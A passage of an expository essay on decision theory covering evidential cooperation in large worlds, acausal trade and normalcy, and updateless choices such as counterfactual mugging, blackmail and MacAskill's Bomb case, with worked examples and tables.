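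How serious this problem is depends on where the range lies. If the agent has a 10% credence in EDT and can defend the claim that *x* is at least 0.1, declining comes out ahead at every value in the range, however wide the range is. At a 1% credence, every value in the range would have to be above 10.25 for the same result. If the range extends below zero, the Wager gives a verdict only when the agent's credence in EDT is too low for even the largest values of *x* to make a difference. With a range up to 3,000, that means a credence below about 0.004%.

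## Whether to serve other agents' values in the hope that they serve one's own

The correlated agents in the earlier cases mostly shared the agent's values or wanted the opposite. In a large universe, many correlated agents may reason much as the agent does but care about things it is indifferent to. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the proposal to benefit the values of such agents, because doing so is evidence that they benefit one's own.

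### From superrationality to ECL

The idea behind ECL goes back to Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 writing on *superrationality*. A superrational player in a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the other player is as rational as she is and will reach the same answer, so she cooperates. EDT and FDT also recommend that exact twins cooperate, and Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, adds that some variants of CDT do too.

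In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld applied the same reasoning to agents who will never meet. Suppose one agent wants as many people as possible to live, wherever they are, and could preserve forests on its planet with little sacrifice. Far away, another agent wants as many forests as possible, wherever they are, and could save lives with little sacrifice. Each gets more of what it values if both help than if neither does. But whatever the other does, each gets more by serving only its own values, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. If the two reason alike, each can take its own decision to help as evidence that the other helps too.

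The agents don't need any contact, because each agent's own decision is its evidence about what the other will do. Ordinary traders communicate so that each can be sure the other will deliver. Both agents do have to care about things they cannot causally affect.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) describes three ways the universe could contain a vast number of such agents. Space may be infinite, or at least far larger than the part we can observe. Our universe may be one bubble among many, as a popular theory of the early universe implies. Or, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, there may be a huge and growing number of parallel branches. Some branches contain agents very similar to us, but they probably share our values too, so we have less to gain from cooperating with them. Chi and Aldred concede that intelligent life could be so rare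 that a finite universe has too few agents for ECL to matter much.

An agent's partners in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) are, roughly, the other agents who practise it. If an agent preserves forests because of an argument about correlation, its choice is good evidence of what other agents who consider that argument will do, but little evidence of what agents who have never thought of it will do.

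The partners don't have to be able to help each other directly. Chi and Aldred give an example with three agents who make decisions in very similar ways.

| Agent | Can keep | Or can give |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B, by clapping her hands |
| B | $1 | $5 to C, by whirring her antenna |
| C | $2 | $7 to A, by stamping her wheel |

A can't help C, the only agent who can help A. But if A thinks of her choice as "keep or give" instead of "clap or don't clap", C faces the same choice. If A's giving is strong evidence that C gives, A should give.

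Chi and Aldred assume that the agents are very similar. When every pair has the same correlation strength *r*, A should give if 7*r* is more than 1, B if 4*r* is more than 1, and C if 5*r* is more than 2. C therefore needs the highest *r*, above 0.4. At an *r* of 0.3, giving might look worthwhile to A until she realises that C has no good reason to give. A then has no reason to give either, and without A's gift, neither does B.

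### When serving other values pays

A simple illustrative model shows when an agent should take part. Each agent can produce 1 unit of good by its own standards or *g* units by the other side's standards. Besides the agent itself, *n* agents share its values and *m* have the other side's values. The agent's choice correlates with another agent's choice with strength *r_s* if they share values and *r_d* if they don't.

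Suppose the agent switches from serving its own values to serving the others'. It loses the unit it would have made. It should also expect r_s × *n* more of the agents who share its values to switch, and each of them stops making a unit that it would have valued. In return, it should expect r_d × *m* more of the others to switch, and each of them makes *g* units for it. Under EDT, switching therefore pays when

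*g* × r_d × *m* > 1 + r_s × *n*.

Suppose *g* is 3, r_s is 0.2 and the two groups are the same size.

| Size of each group | r_d must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 |

The agent's own unit is a large part of the cost in a small group but hardly matters in a large one, where the condition for equal groups becomes *g* × r_d > r_s. If *g* is 3, switching fails once r_d is below a third of r_s.

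Chi and Aldred's model has a million agents, of whom 10,000, including the agent, share its values. Each can "defect" by producing $1 worth of what it values, or "cooperate" by producing $3 worth, spread evenly over everyone's values. The agent's choice raises the probability that another agent does the same by 0.002 if they share values and by 0.001 if they don't. By the agent's values, defecting is worth $1 plus 0.002 × 9,999 × $1, or about $21, and cooperating is worth about $30. Nearly all of that $30, $29.70, comes from agents with other values.

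This answer depends on r_d being half of r_s. If r_d were a quarter of r_s, cooperating would be worth about $15.50 and defecting would still be worth $21. The two are equal when r_d is about 34% of r_s, close to the one-third threshold in the simpler model.

Chi and Aldred say that in a large enough population, the strength of the correlations makes no difference as long as their ratio stays the same. A million agents is not always enough. If both correlations were a hundred times weaker, defecting would be worth $1.20 and cooperating 33 cents, because the agent's own dollar would again be most of what was at stake.

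The gain *g* could come from several sources. An agent that wants to preserve species may be able to save most of those on its planet with few resources, after which using more there achieves little. An agent near a rare resource may be able to make what other agents want more easily than those agents can. Sometimes one project can serve both sides' values, such as creating a world whose inhabitants are happy and knowledgeable. But agents may tend to develop values that suit their surroundings, in which case each would usually be best at serving its own values. Agents may also misjudge what their partners want. If only 40% of their efforts to help succeed, a *g* of 3 falls to 1.2, and r_d has to be above five sixths of r_s.

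### Choosing the compromise

Agents that want to help each other must still decide how much weight to give each set of values. Treutlein proves that to reach a *Pareto optimal* outcome, one in which nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off, all of them have to maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions:

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … 

Different weights would be wasteful. Suppose one agent is willing to let two people die for each extra forest it preserves, while another will let only one person die for every two extra forests. If the first preserves two fewer forests, it can save four more people. If the second then preserves two more forests, it saves one fewer person. There are as many forests as before, and three more people are alive. If both agents had used the same weights, both would have stopped at the same trade-off between lives and forests, and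 no such improvement would have been possible.

The agents still have to choose how to weight each other's utility functions. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the functions in some standard way and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than if it had never joined the compromise. Suppose Dana and Eli are certain to reason alike. Dana can make 1 unit for herself or 3 for Eli, and Eli can make 1 unit for himself or half a unit for Dana. If they maximise the plain sum, Dana makes 3 units for Eli, and Eli makes 1 for himself. Eli ends up with 4 units and Dana with none, though each would have had 1 without the compromise.

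Treutlein prefers to treat the choice as a bargaining problem, even though no bargaining takes place. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without an agreement. If Eli spends everything on Dana and she spends a fraction *a* of her resources on him, her gain is 0.5 − *a* and his is 3*a* − 1. The product is largest when *a* is 5/12. Dana then has about 1.08 units and Eli has 1.25, so both are better off. The outcome still maximises a weighted sum in which Dana's values count three times as much as Eli's.

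Agents who can't communicate need to settle on the same compromise independently. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it the natural choice. The Nash solution follows from some plausible axioms, which distant agents might discover for themselves. But other solutions are also well supported, and the gains depend on what counts as having no agreement, which Treutlein leaves open.

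He also shows how the gains depend on an agent's beliefs about its partners. Suppose there are *N* agents of various types, each type having its own values and circumstances. If what different agents produce simply adds up, an agent of type *t* can expect

(what it makes for itself) + (*N* − 1) × Σ p(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*).

Here p(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability the agent assigns to another agent being of type *t*′, and *u*(*t*′, *t*) is how much good that other agent does by the first agent's standards. When *N* is large, the second part dominates, so a compromise is worthwhile if the expected gain from agents of other types is larger than the expected loss from agents of one's own type. An agent can allow for doubts about how similar the others are by adjusting these probabilities, which again gives *g* × r_d > r_s for two groups of equal size.

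In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of agent have equal resources, and the value each gets from resources rises with the square root of the amount. If each agent thinks that half of the others are of the other type, then in the Nash solution everyone splits their resources equally between the two types' values and gains about 41%. If each thinks that a quarter of the others are of the other type, everyone spends 10% on the other type's values and gains about 5%. Gains shrink quickly because an agent expects fewer partners and expects each of them to give less. With logarithmic returns, where the first resources spent on a set of values do even more good compared with later ones, gains shrink more slowly.

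The standard equilibrium in game theory rules out this cooperation, since each agent does best by serving itself whatever the others do. Treutlein instead uses *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, agents share beliefs about how everyone's actions are correlated, and each agent's actions are the best it can take given what they indicate about the others. Two prisoners who both cooperate can be in such an equilibrium, but Treutlein proves that every outcome that is better for everyone than the standard equilibrium also qualifies. A compromise can therefore make sense to everyone who takes part in it, but the agents still have many compromises to choose from.

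### Partners in unequal positions

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden asks what agents should do when their options differ so much that it's unclear which actions correspond. He answers that an "action" can be as abstract as deciding what to do by a certain procedure. An agent following his procedure looks for a joint policy that covers everybody. Each participant must expect to do better by following the procedure than by pursuing only its own values, and the policy should be fair and easy for others to find.

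Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Under one procedure, Alice pays the $1 and Bob sends *t* dollars. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, so Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *t*. Any *t* between $2 and $2.50 benefits both. Finnveden thinks $2.33 may be the most natural choice, because each then expects to gain about 17 cents. The Nash solution, another reasonable standard of fairness, is $2.25, which gives Alice an expected gain of 12.5 cents and Bob 25 cents.

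In general, let c_AB be how much Alice thinks her following the procedure raises the probability that Bob follows it, and c_BA the reverse. Following it costs Alice l_A and gives Bob g_B, while it costs Bob l_B and gives Alice g_A. If at least one of them can adjust how much to give, a deal that benefits both exists when

c_AB × c_BA × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1.

Finnveden tests this on two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice wants paperclips, and in her world a paperclip costs $6 and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples, and in his world both cost $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up. If each has an influence of 0.1 on the other, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so they make no deal.

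Now suppose there are huge numbers of agents like Alice and huge numbers like Bob, and that each has an influence of 0.2 on the others of its own kind. An agent's own costs then hardly matter compared with those of the others who share its values. The condition becomes

(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1,

where c_AA and c_BB are the influences within each group. This gives 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the groups are equally large, each Bob has to make between two and three paperclips for every paperclip that an Alice gives up.

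The formula doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If there were ten times as many Alices as Bobs, each Bob would have to make between 20 and 30 paperclips for each one that an Alice gave up, but a deal would still be possible. This assumes that everybody knows how large the groups are. Finnveden warns that agents might disagree about the sizes, since each could treat its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common.

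He also describes a case in which his procedure fails. Two agents can each press a button that takes $1 from the presser, takes $1 from a third agent, and gives the other presser $3. If both press, each gains $2 and the third agent loses $2. The third agent can press a button that costs it $1 and gives $1 to each of the others. If all three press, they gain $3 in total. Giving the first two at least the $2 each that they can get without the third would leave the third at least $1 worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The first two would therefore rather cooperate with each other and leave the third out.

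Treutlein studies this problem as *coalitional stability*. A compromise is stable if no group of agents could all do better by leaving it and making their own arrangement. He proves that a stable outcome always exists if each agent's contributions add up and the agents outside a group respond in the way that is worst for it, short of making threats. But there may be no stable outcome if the outsiders go back to serving only themselves. Agents that practise ECL can therefore agree about decision theory and still disagree about whom to cooperate with.

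### Whether agents with different values reason alike

The correlation with agents who have different values is the hardest number to defend in all these models. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should guide the choices of humans, early AI systems, or probably even advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This would make r_d much smaller than r_s in the formula *g* × r_d > r_s.

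The table shows how this affects large groups of equal size. The second column uses the simple model with a *g* of 3. The other two use square-root returns and treat a lower r_d as a lower chance of meeting a partner.

| r_d as a fraction of r_s | Units gained per unit given up | Share of resources spent on the other side | Gain from the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 20% | 12% |
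| 1/3 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.5% |

In the simple model, the agent should stop cooperating once r_d is below a third of r_s. With square-root returns, it should always give something, because the first resources it spends on the other side's values do so much good. But if r_d is a tenth of r_s, it should give only about 1% of its resources, and the gain is tiny. A larger universe doesn't strengthen the case for cooperating, since it multiplies the gains and losses equally.

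One reason r_d might be low is that agents with different values weigh different losses. An agent that wants to save lives has to consider how many people will die if it preserves a forest, as do other agents with its values. An agent that wants forests considers how many forests it would lose by saving people. Even if the two use the same decision theory, they may reach different answers. A link between values and ways of reasoning helps the Evidentialist's Wager, because it gives the agent more allies than opponents among its counterparts, but it is a problem for ECL.

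Chi and Aldred think that both kinds of agent also face the same abstract decision, whether to commit to cooperating with others who practise ECL. Someone who wants forests can ask that question in the same way as someone who wants to save lives. Chi and Aldred also expect successful agents to converge on similar ways of reasoning, so some agents with other values will discover something like ECL, though they acknowledge that this is contested.

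Finnveden similarly replies that the argument for following his procedure is not specific to anyone's values or situation, so one agent's choice to follow it may be strong evidence about the others. But he also expects agents to have more influence on those who are more like them. In his example, a human follower of EDT who thinks that few humans but many AI systems use EDT might have more influence on the average AI than on the average human. The AIs, however, would doubt that they had much influence on humans, which would cancel out her advantage. He is fairly convinced that the first fraction in his large-world formula is below 1 in all reasonable situations. When the two sides are symmetrical, that fraction is (r_d / r_s)². He and DiGiovanni therefore disagree about how far the correlation r_d is below r_s.

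The appeal to an abstract decision seems to work best for an agent that adopts a general policy before working out what the policy will require it to give up. Most people who consider ECL already know their values and have some idea of their options. Such a person can describe her choice as "commit to cooperating" or as "spend this year's donations on forests", and the two descriptions may give very different correlations. If r_d is high only under the first description, she needs a reason to use that description other than that it makes cooperation look worthwhile.

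An agent that doubts that r_d is high can still do some favors, as long as they sacrifice little enough of what it values. If r_d is a twentieth of r_s, a favor is worthwhile when *g* is above 20, provided the other side can offer similarly good terms.

DiGiovanni has since written that his argument "basically holds up", though he thinks other topics matter more. Jim also argues, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, that ECL shouldn't change altruists' priorities. He considered his piece superseded by DiGiovanni's and says it may not reflect his current views.

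### Acausal trade

In *acausal trade*, agents also cooperate without contact, but each helps only if it predicts that the other will help in return. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* points out that a party to such a trade usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating, while an agent practising ECL doesn't.

The parties don't need to reason alike if one can predict the other. Suppose a distant agent will produce 3 units of value for us if it predicts that we will give up 1 unit for it, and its predictions are right with probability *p*. Giving up the unit raises the probability of its help by 2*p* − 1, so under EDT we should give it up if 3 × (2*p* − 1) > 1, that is, if *p* is above two thirds. DiGiovanni's objection doesn't apply here, because a good predictor could have an utterly different mind from ours. But we also have to know that the agent exists and what it would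 do, which is far more than ECL requires.

If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each simulation will contain further simulations, and neither agent may ever finish. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that writing out proofs about each other would be more efficient. One result he mentions, Payor's Lemma, can be proved in a few lines of logic.

Let *x* be the statement that both agents cooperate, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove that □*x* implies *x*, in other words, that if mutual cooperation is provable, it happens. Together, their rules guarantee that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. It follows that they cooperate:

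1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is true as well. A proof of *x* therefore gives a proof of "□*x* → *x*", so □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
2. By the agents' rules, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Combining this with step 1 gives □*x* → *x*.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of "□*x* → *x*", so □(□*x* → *x*) is true. By the agents' rules, *x* follows.

A commenter on Critch's essay asks whether proof-based cooperation is the same as ECL, since ECL also involves cooperating only with agents who will cooperate if you do. The two coincide for exact copies that can prove they will act alike. In other cases, agents that rely on proofs have to know each other's rules but can think in unrelated ways. ECL doesn't require agents to know each other's rules, but they have to think somewhat alike.

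### Whether the result would be ordinary morality

Critch thinks it is more efficient to work out what a whole community of distant reasoners would broadly agree on than to trade in pairs, and he doesn't expect trades between pairs of civilizations to matter most. Working out what the community would agree on would produce norms more than bargains, and he thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something like this. Nearly all civilizations have boundaries of some kind, such as skins, fences and borders, whereas most have no particular interest in paperclips. It's easy to think of a rule against crossing someone's boundary without consent, and to imagine others thinking of it too. Critch concludes that acausal considerations mostly push us a little further towards familiar values such as honesty, nonviolence and respect for others.

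He calls this "acausal normalcy". Its advantage over ECL's weighted sum is that a civilization can respect boundaries without knowing what its partners ultimately want. But if Treutlein is right, agents that follow general norms while each pursues its own values miss some possible gains. One answer is that agents would need norms even to merge their values, for example to decide whom to include and what to do about an agent that had exaggerated its preferences to get more weight.

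Even if the norms are familiar, agents might devote an unfamiliar amount of resources to them. Another comment on *Acausal normalcy* says that ECL implies a single best compromise morality, and that one's own values should therefore inform one's actions "only to a very minor degree". In Chi and Aldred's model, an agent that cooperates spends 99% of what it makes on values it doesn't share. People who keep promises and respect their neighbors' fences don't spend most of their resources this way, so doing it for acausal reasons would not be normal. Critch's conclusion is therefore more plausible if acausal reasons are fairly weak, as they would be if r_d were much lower than r_s.

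### What proponents would change

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden recommends caring more about the "universe-wide" values of other people and of evolved aliens. Someone has such values if she would choose her acts mainly for their impact on places beyond our reach, provided that impact were large enough. He thinks that, among humans, this matters most for people who want to improve the long-term future. Some mainly want to create very good futures and others mainly want to prevent terrible ones, and ECL gives each group a reason to care more about what the other wants.

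ECL could also make moral campaigning less attractive. Treutlein, summarising Oesterheld, explains that if an agent campaigns for its own particular values, that is evidence that others campaign for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out. A more modest approach is to adopt rules of thumb, such as avoiding acts that greatly damage what correlated agents value. Such rules require only a rough idea of those agents' values, and when r_d is low they may be most of what ECL can justify.

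Proponents also apply ECL to future AI systems, which may have far more power than we do to benefit distant values. Chi and Aldred think it may be important to make advanced AI cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it ends up with the goals its builders intended. Treutlein adds that if the possible gains are vast, it becomes more important for AI systems to share the views on decision theory that humans would reach after careful reflection. He cautions that promoting ECL could worsen other risks from advanced AI.

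Some of this advice doesn't depend on acausal influence. The two groups who disagree about the long-term future live on the same planet, so they can talk, make agreements and see whether the other side keeps them. They may already have enough causal reason to respect each other's aims. ECL makes a practical difference only where it supports doing more than that, such as making a sacrifice for the values of beings who could never reciprocate, and the case for doing so depends on r_d.

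## Whether to give up a payoff already in view for the sake of a policy

In all the sacrifices discussed so far, the agent's act was evidence of some good that the agent couldn't affect. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should sometimes accept a loss even when its act neither causes any good nor is evidence of any.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid if the coin had landed tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the money, and nothing else depends on its answer.

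Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying is worth −$100. Omega doesn't have to be perfect for the policy to be a good one. If she is right with probability *a* whichever policy the agent has, paying raises the chance of the prize after heads from 1 − *a* to *a*, and it is the better policy whenever *a* is above 0.505.

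Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains. Paying causes only a loss. It isn't good news either, because the agent knows that the coin landed tails, and what Omega would have done after heads makes no difference to the world it is in. (If Omega came back regularly, a follower of CDT could pay to improve its chances in later rounds.)

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing an agent might observe. An agent that makes an *updateless choice* follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in, so it pays Omega.

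The name "updateless" suggests an agent that ignores evidence, and MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), objects on those grounds. Suppose you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice, but you should obviously have hummus. Abram Demski replies in a comment that the best policy, even by your earlier beliefs, is to eat whichever you turn out to like. An updateless agent therefore usually uses its evidence in the ordinary way. It chooses differently only when what it would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

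A symmetrical version of the mugging makes the policy look even better. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer for certain, and an agent that never pays gets nothing. But a follower of EDT can pay here too, because paying after tails is evidence that it would have paid after heads. Paying is worth $100 to it if doing so raises that probability by more than one percentage point. Paying in the original mugging is harder to justify, because after tails the agent can no longer win the prize.

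### Boxes with visible contents

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in box A. If the predictor is 99% reliable, an agent that would leave the $1,000 can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, assuming it takes the $1,000 when box B is empty. An agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000. But once an agent sees that both boxes are full, leaving the $1,000 makes it $1,000 poorer.

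Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case of Derek Parfit's. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT or EDT sees no reason to pay, so the driver usually leaves such agents to die. Many people think one should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two cases have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge them differently because of how they are described, and note that refusing to pay means betraying somebody who saved your life. A causalist can likewise say that she would pay out of gratitude, which would give her no reason to burn $1,000 if her rescuer were an unfeeling machine that had made this its condition.

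The distant-town case also has a transparent version, in which the agent reads an accurate report from the town before it chooses. The predictor sent the ten doses if and only if she foresaw that the agent would decline its own dose after reading that the ten had arrived.

| Policy | Expected survivors | Survivors if the report says the doses arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Decline if the doses arrived, otherwise take the dose | 9.91 | 10 |
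| Always take the dose | 1.10 | 11 |

Unlike a follower of EDT, an updateless agent declines and lets its patient die even after it reads that the doses have arrived and knows that the ten people in the town are already safe.

### Refusing a threat

An updateless agent may also refuse to give in to threats. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines an agent that would be ruined if something it has done became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the agent is certain that it will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, the agent should refuse, because agents that refuse are much less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the agent is already being blackmailed and avoiding blackmail is not one of its options. He admits that neither side can prove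 its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz doesn't give the figures needed to tell whether refusing is the better policy. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens only agents she expects to pay.

| Demand | Blackmailer's error rate | Expected loss for an agent that pays | Expected loss for an agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 100 | $0.99 | $10,000 |
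| $1 | 1 in 10 million | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100 | $99,000 | $10,000 |

An updateless agent should therefore pay $1 to a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time. Refusing is better only if her error rate is below about one in a million. Schwarz's objection still applies to a blackmailer that accurate, since the agent then accepts ruin to save a dollar. A policy of refusing also doesn't help against someone who makes threats without considering how people will respond. A government that has promised nuclear retaliation faces a similar choice if its enemy attacks anyway, because carrying out the threat can no longer prevent the attack.

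### Which agents fare better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. Followers of FDT nearly always find the transparent box full, while followers of CDT and EDT nearly always find it empty. They add that anyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one we hoped she would never learn. MacAskill replies that the theory we should hope she follows depends on her circumstances. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, we would hope she followed another.

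Schwarz says that the comparison depends on what we count. Among agents facing two full boxes, those who take both get more, and among agents facing a blackmailer, those who pay lose less. FDT does better only if we also count how often its followers get into good or bad situations. An engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime would count this. Schwarz thinks the engineer's question is sensible, but he doesn't think the answer shows that refusing to pay the $1 is rational.

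MacAskill explains the same point by distinguishing a criterion for right acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but good players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. A causalist can likewise say that paying after tails is the wrong act even though it is best to be the kind of agent that pays. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. Part of this dispute is about the word, since both sides agree that, before Omega makes her prediction, it is better to become an agent that pays. They still disagree about what an agent should do once the coin has landed tails and it is free to refuse.

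Even the engineer's question has no general answer, because somebody might reward or punish agents for the theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do or would do, not on how they decide. Schwarz answers that causalists won't consider Newcomb's problem fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

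In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes comparing how a population would do if everyone had to follow a given theory, for example because of education or public policy. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is his own, which tells each agent to maximise what it believes its utility would be if it acted in a given way. In the transparent-box problem, the result would depend on when the rule took effect. If a rule that everyone must leave the $1,000 took effect before the predictor studied them, they would be far richer on average. If it took effect after she had filled the boxes, everyone with two full boxes would be $1,000 poorer.

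Schwarz also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make people's lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. If FDT advised against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT advises him to have one. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless and has a better life. A commenter replies that if each generation had followed FDT and chosen not to have children, there would be nobody to have the better life. Whether this reply helps FDT depends on whether the comparison should include people who never exist.

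### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *Bomb* case raises the stakes of sticking to a policy. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking it will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right box. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

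FDT recommends taking the left box. If burning to death is as bad as losing *V* dollars, a policy of taking that box even when it contains a bomb has an expected loss of *V* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, and a policy of taking the right box loses about $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless *V* is above 10²⁶. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent that is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the one with the best outcome.

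Demski answers that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across everything that could have happened. Almost all agents with a policy of taking the left box find it empty and save $100. MacAskill's description starts with the rare agent that finds a bomb there, which makes the policy look worse than it is. But that agent gains nothing from the $100 that others would have saved.

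Another commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the case doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have chosen that box, so an agent that sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake. Even an updateless agent then takes the right box. The version in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* rules out this reading by stipulating that the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

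In that version, the agent might itself be the simulation. As in Newcomb's problem, this gives it a causal reason to do what the policy requires if it cares about the real agent. But if it is selfish, caring only about whichever of the two it is, it should take the right box, since this saves its life if it is real and loses nothing it cares about if it is the simulation. A further comment replies that even a selfish agent would have bound itself to take the left box before opening its eyes. But an agent that did not do so still has no selfish reason to take the left box and burn.

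MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes follow the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the calculators compute different things, but if the foreign convention is the opposite of ours, they compute the same thing. Schwarz has a related worry about FDT's impossible suppositions, since anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Neither problem arises in counterfactual mugging if the agent knows how reliable Omega is, because the agent can then calculate what each policy is worth.

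*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to avoid such suppositions more generally. It describes agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict and use their own actions as evidence about it. It claims that these agents can act on their similarity to other agents, as FDT intends, without having to imagine that mathematics is different. But this is a form of EDT, so it may explain why an agent should cooperate with its twin without giving the agent any reason to pay after tails.

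### How much the agent should forget

Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should endorse its own use. FDT can fail this test if an agent considers only what its procedure recommends in the situation it knows it is in. Suppose two selfish agents use the same procedure, and a coin toss gives one of them a red card and the other a blue card. The red-card agent can give up $100 to send the other $300, and the blue-card agent can give up $100 to send the other $200.

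An agent that has seen its red card can ask what would happen if its procedure recommended giving to holders of red cards. It would lose $100, and because the other agent has a blue card, nothing else would change. The agent with the blue card reasons in the same way, so both keep their money. Before they saw their cards, each would have preferred a procedure that gives whatever the card, which is worth

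0.5 × ($200 − $100) + 0.5 × ($300 − $100) = $150.

The remedy is for the agent to choose a policy for both cards at once, from a point before it knows which one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents. But two agents that have always had different roles have always known their roles, so they would have to imagine not knowing them and then decide what else to imagine not knowing.

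An agent facing Omega has the same difficulty, because the best policy can depend on which beliefs it uses to judge policies. A natural choice is what it would have believed if it had known about the offer but not about the toss. The agent may never have had those beliefs, since it first heard of the offer after the coin landed, and beliefs from further back can lead to a different policy. Suppose a second predictor might have come instead of Omega, asked for nothing, and given $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent once gave probability *p* to Omega being the one to come, a policy of paying was then worth $4,950 × *p*, and refusing was worth $10,000 × (1 − *p*). If it thought the two predictors equally likely, refusing was the better policy. The agent should then refuse if it judges its policy by those earlier beliefs, even though it should pay if it judges from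 the moment Omega arrived.

Omega could also base her offer on whether some distant digit of pi is odd or even. To judge its policy from before it knew the digit, the agent has to imagine not knowing a fact of arithmetic that could not have been otherwise. If it goes back far enough, it also loses its reasons for thinking that Omega is reliable, or returns to false beliefs it held as a child. It would be foolish to follow a policy because it once looked good on the basis of a mistake. An updateless agent needs a rule that lets it use evidence that corrects its mistakes but not the news that the coin landed tails. Demski's suggestion works for a puzzle whose author specifies the initial probabilities, but nobody specifies them in the real world.

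### Binding oneself in advance

A causalist can get many of the same benefits more easily. Before the toss, an agent that expects to meet Omega can leave $100 with a friend, with firm instructions to give it to Omega if the coin lands tails. This causes Omega to predict that she will get her money, so CDT recommends it. The arrangement is worth $4,950 if the agent is sure to meet Omega, and $49.50 if the chance of meeting her is 1%.

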